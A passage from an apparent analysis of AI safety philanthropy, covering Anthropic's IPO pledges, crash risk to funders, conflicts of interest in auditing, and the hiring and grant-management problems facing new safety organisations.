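Small projects may fall outside this system. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which describes a public database of AI safety funding opportunities, argues that the large funders are best suited to big grants, repeat grantees and people already in their networks. It gives the example of a project that needs $30,000 to survive another quarter. Outsiders cannot easily tell such a project from one that is fully funded. Tailwind's $200,000 minimum is sensible for a team that wants to build an organisation, but it excludes these smaller requests.

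### Money from AI companies

Much of the money founders hope for will come from shareholders in AI companies. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, though his projection assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on AI companies' valuations. For example, Redwood, which OpenAI brought in to help investigate the attack on Hugging Face, relies on Coefficient Giving.

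Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026. Its seven co-founders had promised to give away 80% of their shares, a commitment worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Earlier in the year, *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published by Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, had put the co-founders' pledges at about $37.8 billion, using February's valuation. The roughly threefold increase over nine months need not reflect any additional giving.

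Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reports that Anthropic's shares dropped below the offer price within a week, and points out that the company's founders can revoke their pledges, which are voluntary. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Some of the money will go to global health, animal welfare and other causes. The founder of a new project who needs to pay salaries in January therefore can't rely on any of this money.

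*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Austin Chen, 2026) asks how likely a crash is, meaning something like an 80% fall in the value or revenue of the leading AI companies within two years, and how badly it would hurt safety funders. Chen wrote the questions for a strategy summit in October and published them in November with comments from about five people. One commenter, who is generally optimistic about the companies, reported that the AI model Claude put the chance of a crash at 10%, but the commenter would have guessed higher.

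An 80% fall would reduce the co-founders' pledges from $112 billion to about $22 billion. This would still be more than 20 times what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI safety in 2026, but donors who had just lost most of their wealth might reconsider their pledges. New organisations would be especially vulnerable, because they would have few reserves and no other funders. The collapse of one donor, FTX, in 2022 caused a lot of trouble for the projects at Effective Ventures.

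One of Chen's commenters suggested that a crash might matter less because money for AI safety would be worth less if AI development slowed. This would be true if the companies failed because their models stopped improving. But Chen points out that a government might instead shut down Anthropic in favour of a rival. Much of the money for AI safety could then disappear even though the danger remained.

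Chen also suspects that established donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have a lot of their wealth in AI. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, may have less direct exposure than Chen suspects. Forbes India's *Change agents* estimated their Anthropic stake at $500 million, compared with about $21 billion in Moskovitz's personal fortune and their private foundation. They had moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The estimate predates Anthropic's flotation, so the stake may now be worth much more. Moskovitz made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, now also develops AI.

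A well-funded safety organisation can still face a conflict of interest. AVERI, which wants independent auditors to examine AI companies, has accepted donations from those companies' employees. These donors may want tougher scrutiny, and Brundage says they "know where the bodies are buried". But if they own shares in their employers, a damaging audit could reduce the value of their next gift. An auditor would be safer with money from several sources, including governments or customers that own no shares in the companies being audited. The Alignment Project has government funders, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also support it. OpenAI says its contribution does not influence which projects the institute selects.

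### Hiring from the same small group

Large grants help founders compete with AI companies for staff. Resolution says it pays well above the usual rates at universities and nonprofits, though it cannot match the shares that the leading AI companies offer. It wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, while the Future of Humanity Institute took more than a decade to reach about 40.

There may not be enough experienced people for every organisation that can now afford them. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* concedes that a shortage of researchers who could join founding teams already makes it harder to use the available funding, and that the organisation's own recruitment may make the shortage worse. Resolution does not plan to hire early-career people who would need much mentoring. If it hires researchers from smaller organisations, those groups may lose the people who could have trained newcomers.

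The Mathematical AI Safety Institute might ease the shortage by bringing in mathematicians who have never worked on AI safety. It aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and 30 to 100 for September, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that advertised both the institute and Tailwind. People who already understand AI will have to find time to teach the new hires enough to be useful.

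The institute's first grant will not last long at that size. If each mathematician cost $200,000 a year, 30 people would cost $2 million for a four-month semester, but 100 people for a full year would cost $20 million. The institute would need to raise more money before it knew whether its first visitors had done anything valuable.

### Faster grants, harder management

A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This spares founders months of waiting but leaves fewer people to notice a mistake, which could be expensive if the founder is a brilliant researcher who has never managed anyone.

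Almost a third of Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution depends partly on successful hiring, so the funder can hold money back if the organisation fails to grow. This is better than paying for 80 researchers who may never join. Resolution also plans to give several research directors, all reporting to Irving, control over hiring and research in their own areas. This could preserve some of the independence of a small team, but the directors will still have to agree on how to share computing power when it is scarce.

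A funder has much less control over what an organisation later becomes, and stopping a grant would not undo what the organisation had already built with it. Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, when OpenAI presented itself mainly as a safety-minded research group. OpenAI is now one of the companies that AVERI wants outsiders to audit.

A Tailwind grant would fund our three researchers for perhaps a year and a half. They could work with a fiscal sponsor and pay an engineer properly, which Coordinal could not do. They would still have to persuade that engineer to join a team of three when Resolution, Redwood and the AI companies were all hiring. One of the researchers would probably also have to spend less time on the evaluation and more on managing the people who build it.
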